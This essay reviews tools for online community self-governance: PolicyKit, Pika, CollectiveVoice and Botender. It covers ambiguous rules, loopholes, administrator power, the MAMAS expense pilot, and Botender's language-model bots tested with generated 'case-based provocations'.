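Seth Frey, who studies online self-government at the University of California, Davis, gives a good example in *When policies are written by humans*, a post on the blog Enfascination. He compares two lists of hiring qualifications, both based on real ones. Each starts by saying that people with the following qualifications may apply. The first asks for five years of experience, three letters of reference and up-to-date certifications. The second reads: Ph.D., J.D. (an American law degree), M.A.

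Most readers will assume that an applicant must meet every requirement in the first list but only one in the second. The wording doesn't mark this difference, so readers infer it from what they know about hiring. A program that treated both lists the same way would either require three degrees or accept someone with three letters and no experience.

The numbers are ambiguous too. "Five" years of experience presumably means "at least five", since an applicant with six would be welcome. But "three" letters may mean exactly three, because an employer might reasonably send back an application with four. "Or" also has two meanings. It can allow both options, since nobody would reject a candidate for having earned an M.A. on the way to a Ph.D., but a student who has to choose between the B.A. and B.S. versions of a degree can have only one.

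Frey considers this a serious problem for programs that interpret existing rules and a smaller one for tools that help people write new ones. A tool's developer can make rule writers state whether they mean "and" or "or", which makes the resulting rule unambiguous. Frey names Pika and PolicyKit as tools that do this. The post is undated but probably from 2025, since Enfascination lists it directly after one from 1 January 2025. Frey co-wrote *Modular Politics* with Zhang and is a research director at Metagov, and so is not a neutral observer.

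Frey is right that code has only one meaning, but it may not be the one the author intended. Pika joins filters with "and" and has no "or", so its form doesn't let the author choose between them. Suppose a community wants a vote whenever a new member renames any channel, and also whenever anybody renames #general. An author who adds a filter for new members and another for #general gets a policy that applies only when a new member renames #general. The 2020 jury policy, which stays open even after two "no" votes, has a similar problem. A mismatch between the author's intent and the code can be harder to notice than an ambiguous sentence, because nobody has a reason to ask what the rule means.

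Some rules should probably stay out of code. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "Assume good intentions", which no program can enforce. PolicyKit therefore also stores plain documents that people interpret themselves. Members change these documents through the same kind of proposal and vote that they use to change a policy.

### Getting around the rules

People bound by a policy may want to escape it. Administrators can do this most easily, because withdrawing its access to the platform uninstalls PolicyKit. Zhang and colleagues concede that software outside a platform can never fully replace the platform's own permissions, but argue that communities have this problem anyway, because an administrator can always ignore the rules or delete the whole community.

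That reply is fair, but it means PolicyKit depends on the administrator's cooperation most when members are in conflict with the administrator. It may still help a little, because everybody can see when an administrator uninstalls the software after losing a vote, whereas one who never got round to holding the vote has an excuse.

People other than administrators can also have special power. PolicyKit has its own roles, and one kind of permission lets a member carry out a type of action regardless of any policy that governs it. New communities start without such exemptions, but members can vote to create them. A few people also control the server and its database, whether a community uses the researchers' server or sets up its own. Zhang and colleagues suggest that distributed systems might eventually reduce the risk this creates.

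A subtler danger is that a policy's author can leave a loophole in the code, on purpose or by accident. Zhang and colleagues compare the result to a complicated legal document that only a lawyer can check. Policies can also conflict when several govern the same action, and in the 2020 system, policy authors had to do awkward extra work to specify which should take precedence.

PolicyKit's main safeguard is an audit log that records every action, whether it passed, and which policy decided it. Members who are surprised by an outcome can look up its cause and propose an action to reverse it. PolicyKit requires every action to be reversible for this reason, but a reversal can't undo every effect, since deleting a message doesn't help much once everyone has read it.

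A community can also try out a policy before enforcing it. Whoever writes the policy leaves the `pass` and `fail` functions empty, so it reaches decisions without carrying them out, and members check the log to see what it would have done. If they like the results, they vote to fill in the functions. This should work well for an automatic rule, such as a banned-word filter. It is probably less informative for a jury, since jurors who know their votes don't count may not bother to deliberate.

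If a faulty policy blocks all further decisions, Zhang and colleagues propose restarting the government from the beginning or rolling back a number of actions. They add that this emergency power would need protection against abuse, since a member who lost an important vote might declare an emergency to undo it.

### Good rules and bad ones

A community can have all of these safeguards and still write an unwise policy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people can use PolicyKit to build governments that are "just or unjust, efficient or bureaucratic". They suggest that the software could offer advice from research while someone writes a policy. One study they cite found that after moderators removed people's posts, those who received an explanation were less likely to break the rules again. Someone writing a removal policy could see that finding and add a message explaining the removal.

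Wang and colleagues also leave the question open, arguing that good governance varies from one community to another. They tried to stock Pika's library with sound components, drawing on earlier research and their experience running PolicyKit with a few communities. They expect communities to learn by repeatedly revising their policies. In the long run, they would like an "app store" for governance, where researchers could see which policies communities use and compare them.

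Popularity would be a weak guide to quality, since communities may copy a policy because it is easy to find. Revision works only if members notice that a policy is doing harm and the policy for changing policies lets them fix it. If every constitutional change requires unanimity, one member who is happy with the current rules can block any such change.

Making rules easier to enforce may also increase their number. One of Pika's non-programmer participants had a policy idea but saw no point in documenting it without a way to enforce it, and thought Pika would push administrators to work out what rules they wanted. The participant meant this as praise, and written rules are usually fairer than unwritten ones. But Zhang and colleagues note that online communities' rules can grow into bureaucracies, and a convenient form removes one obstacle to that growth.

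Frey raises a more basic worry in *What if governance technologies are the last thing we need?* (2025), which suggests that taking notes, running meetings and reaching agreement by hand may keep a group in practice at governing itself. Members also learn from the tedious work who is reliable. Elsewhere on the blog, Frey cites a case from Nepal that Elinor Ostrom and Ganesh Shivakoti described. Farmers there shared water fairly while they had to maintain dirt irrigation canals together, but stopped doing so after the state paid for concrete canals that needed less upkeep.

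The case is striking, but it is only one, and a Slack workspace differs from an irrigation system in many ways. Governing by hand also wears out the few people who do it. Frey admits that members might learn the same skills from more meaningful work. The objection seems strongest against policies that leave people with nothing to do. A jury policy automates the random selection of jurors and the vote count, but the three jurors still have to talk to each other and decide.

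### Grocery bills in Slack

The best available evidence from a working community comes from CollectiveVoice, which Elefante and Vincent's paper of the same name describes as a no-code version of PolicyKit. It handles expenses on Open Collective, a group-finance platform where administrators approve or reject expenses and other members have no say.

The team first interviewed 15 leaders and stewards of self-governing communities in the United States and Europe, including mutual aid groups, open-source projects and shared houses. According to Metagov, these communities spread their work over several platforms and wanted different procedures for different expenses. For example, a small recurring bill might need approval from one other member, while a large, unusual one might go to a jury of four. They also wanted participation to be easy and shared money to be handled more transparently.

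In May 2023 the team set up CollectiveVoice with MAMAS (Mutual Aid Medford & Somerville), a group that spends about $7,500 a month distributing groceries. Its members buy the food and submit receipts for reimbursement. A representative of the group wrote the reimbursement policy without coding. Each new receipt on Open Collective triggered a message in the group's Slack workspace, where members voted with emoji. CollectiveVoice automatically approved the expense if enough people voted yes, and rejected it if too few did or if there were "no" votes.

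This policy counts silence as a "no". That is a sensible precaution when a group is deciding whether to spend money, but a MAMAS member had already paid for the groceries. If everyone else was busy that week, the member could be refused a reimbursement that nobody objected to. Metagov does not report whether or how often this happened. After trying a policy for a few weeks, a community might want to change details such as how it counts silence.

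Three months later the team asked Skylar Karzhevsky, a lead organiser of MAMAS, how things had gone. Karzhevsky reported benefits including a better distribution of work among the group's leaders, more transparency and more participation. This is one organiser's account, and Karzhevsky also co-wrote the article that reports it. The article's other two authors, Elefante and Vincent, worked on the tool, as did Vincent's three co-authors on Pika, Wang, Rukanskaitė and Zhang. Metagov gives no figures for how many people voted before and after, or how long reimbursements took.

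The pilot shows that a mutual aid group could write a policy without coding and use it to handle real money, which no laboratory study could establish. But the team had planned to support about five communities, and Metagov's account covers only MAMAS.

### Few users so far

PolicyKit has not spread widely. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues left long-term field studies of PolicyKit to future work. Wang and colleagues had several years of experience with PolicyKit to draw on when they wrote the Pika paper, but they reported that only "a few communities" were actively using it. They also called for long-term studies of Pika, and Wang's publication list still includes none.

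Low adoption of PolicyKit does not show that communities are happy with administrators and moderators. A community cannot adopt it without an administrator's consent, and most have probably never heard of it. It is also hard to maintain. Wang and colleagues note that platforms often change the interfaces that outside programs depend on, so somebody has to keep repairing the connections. A research group may struggle to keep doing that for years, particularly after the paper is out. Most communities may also not want a jury to decide channel names. The available evidence can't separate these explanations.

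### Instructions in plain words

Pika uses a form because computers used to need exact instructions. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, accept instructions in ordinary sentences, and Frey thinks they now encode enough cultural knowledge to tell from context whether a list means "and" or "or". A community might therefore write its rules in plain words instead of filling in the form.

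Botender lets communities do something like this on Discord. Tzu-Sheng Kuo of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues, including Zhang, presented it at CHI 2026. Members write tasks for a shared bot. Each task has a trigger, which describes when the bot should act, and an action, which describes what it should do. A language model compares each new message with the triggers. If a message matches a trigger for advertisements posted in the wrong channel, for example, the bot might reply and suggest a better channel.

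Anyone with access can propose a new task or edit a proposed one. The difficulty is that people who write instructions for a language model tend to think about one situation and forget the others. Botender therefore uses language models to invent situations that might expose a problem, which Kuo and colleagues call "case-based provocations". There are three kinds:

- Some exploit vague wording. Members may all agree to ban "inappropriate language" and then disagree about a particular joke.
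- Some exploit wording that is too narrow. A list of banned words can catch a harmless use of one word and miss an insult that is not on the list.
- Some look for harm to the community as a whole, such as a bot that corrects newcomers so strictly that they stop posting.

For each kind of problem, Botender first looks for a suspicious phrase in the instructions. It then writes a message that might cause trouble, gets the bot's actual reply, and checks whether the reply shows the problem. Members vote on whether the reply is good or bad. After an edit, Botender runs the saved cases again so people can see whether fixing one problem has brought back another.

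Kuo and colleagues tested this in two ways. In an online experiment, participants compared the provocations with ordinary generated test cases and found the provocations better at revealing ways to improve a bot and at bringing out possible disagreements. The researchers then ran Botender on six Discord servers for five days, and members adapted bots to their communities' needs. Unlike Pika's studies, this trial took place in real communities. But five days is too short to learn whether members will keep maintaining a bot after the novelty wears off, or how a bot affects a community over a year.

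The provocations would also be useful for Pika. Suppose the person writing the jury policy saw this case before finishing: "Two of the three jurors vote no within five minutes. The proposal stays open for two more days." A writer who had never thought about early defeats would notice the problem immediately, without reading any code.

Revising plain-language instructions is difficult even for one person. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (CHI 2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of building a personal content filter. Their 37 participants, all non-programmers, labelled examples, wrote rules and wrote prompts for a language model. Prompts performed best, but participants preferred different methods in different situations and had trouble refining their filters with all three. Some added examples or rule-like conditions to their prompts. A community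 would face the same trouble, and its members may also want different things.

### Deciding and judging

These tools do a different job from Pika, so they are not faster replacements for it. A Pika policy sets how a community reaches a decision. The filters in the 2025 experiment evaluate content, and Botender checks whether a message fits a description and then writes a reply.

A language model adds little to a vote count. Members need to know in advance that two votes out of three are enough, and they need the rule to work the same way every time, especially when the losing side is angry. A small change to a policy should also have a predictable effect. In Pika, raising the number of jurors from three to five does not change which channels the policy governs, whereas rewording one sentence of a prompt can change a bot's behaviour in situations its author had not considered.

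Botender is better suited than Pika to judging content. Pika can test whether a message starts with a certain word, but no combination of such filters will reliably recognise an advertisement. Mistakes also do fairly little harm in the version of Botender that Kuo and colleagues tested, because the bot can only reply to messages. They designed it so that it could later take stronger actions, such as banning users, and a wrong judgement would then do much more harm.

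Botender itself relies on a fixed procedure to determine who controls the bot. By default, a change needs three upvotes before anyone can deploy it, which is very easy to get on a server with thousands of members. Only administrators can enter the channel where changes are discussed, unless they let others in.

The two approaches can also work together. Zhang and colleagues had already described a PolicyKit policy that sends each comment to Perspective, an outside service that scores text for toxicity, and filters out those it rates as toxic. A more cautious community could use the score only to pick out difficult cases for a jury of three members, who would decide them by a rule that everyone had seen beforehand.
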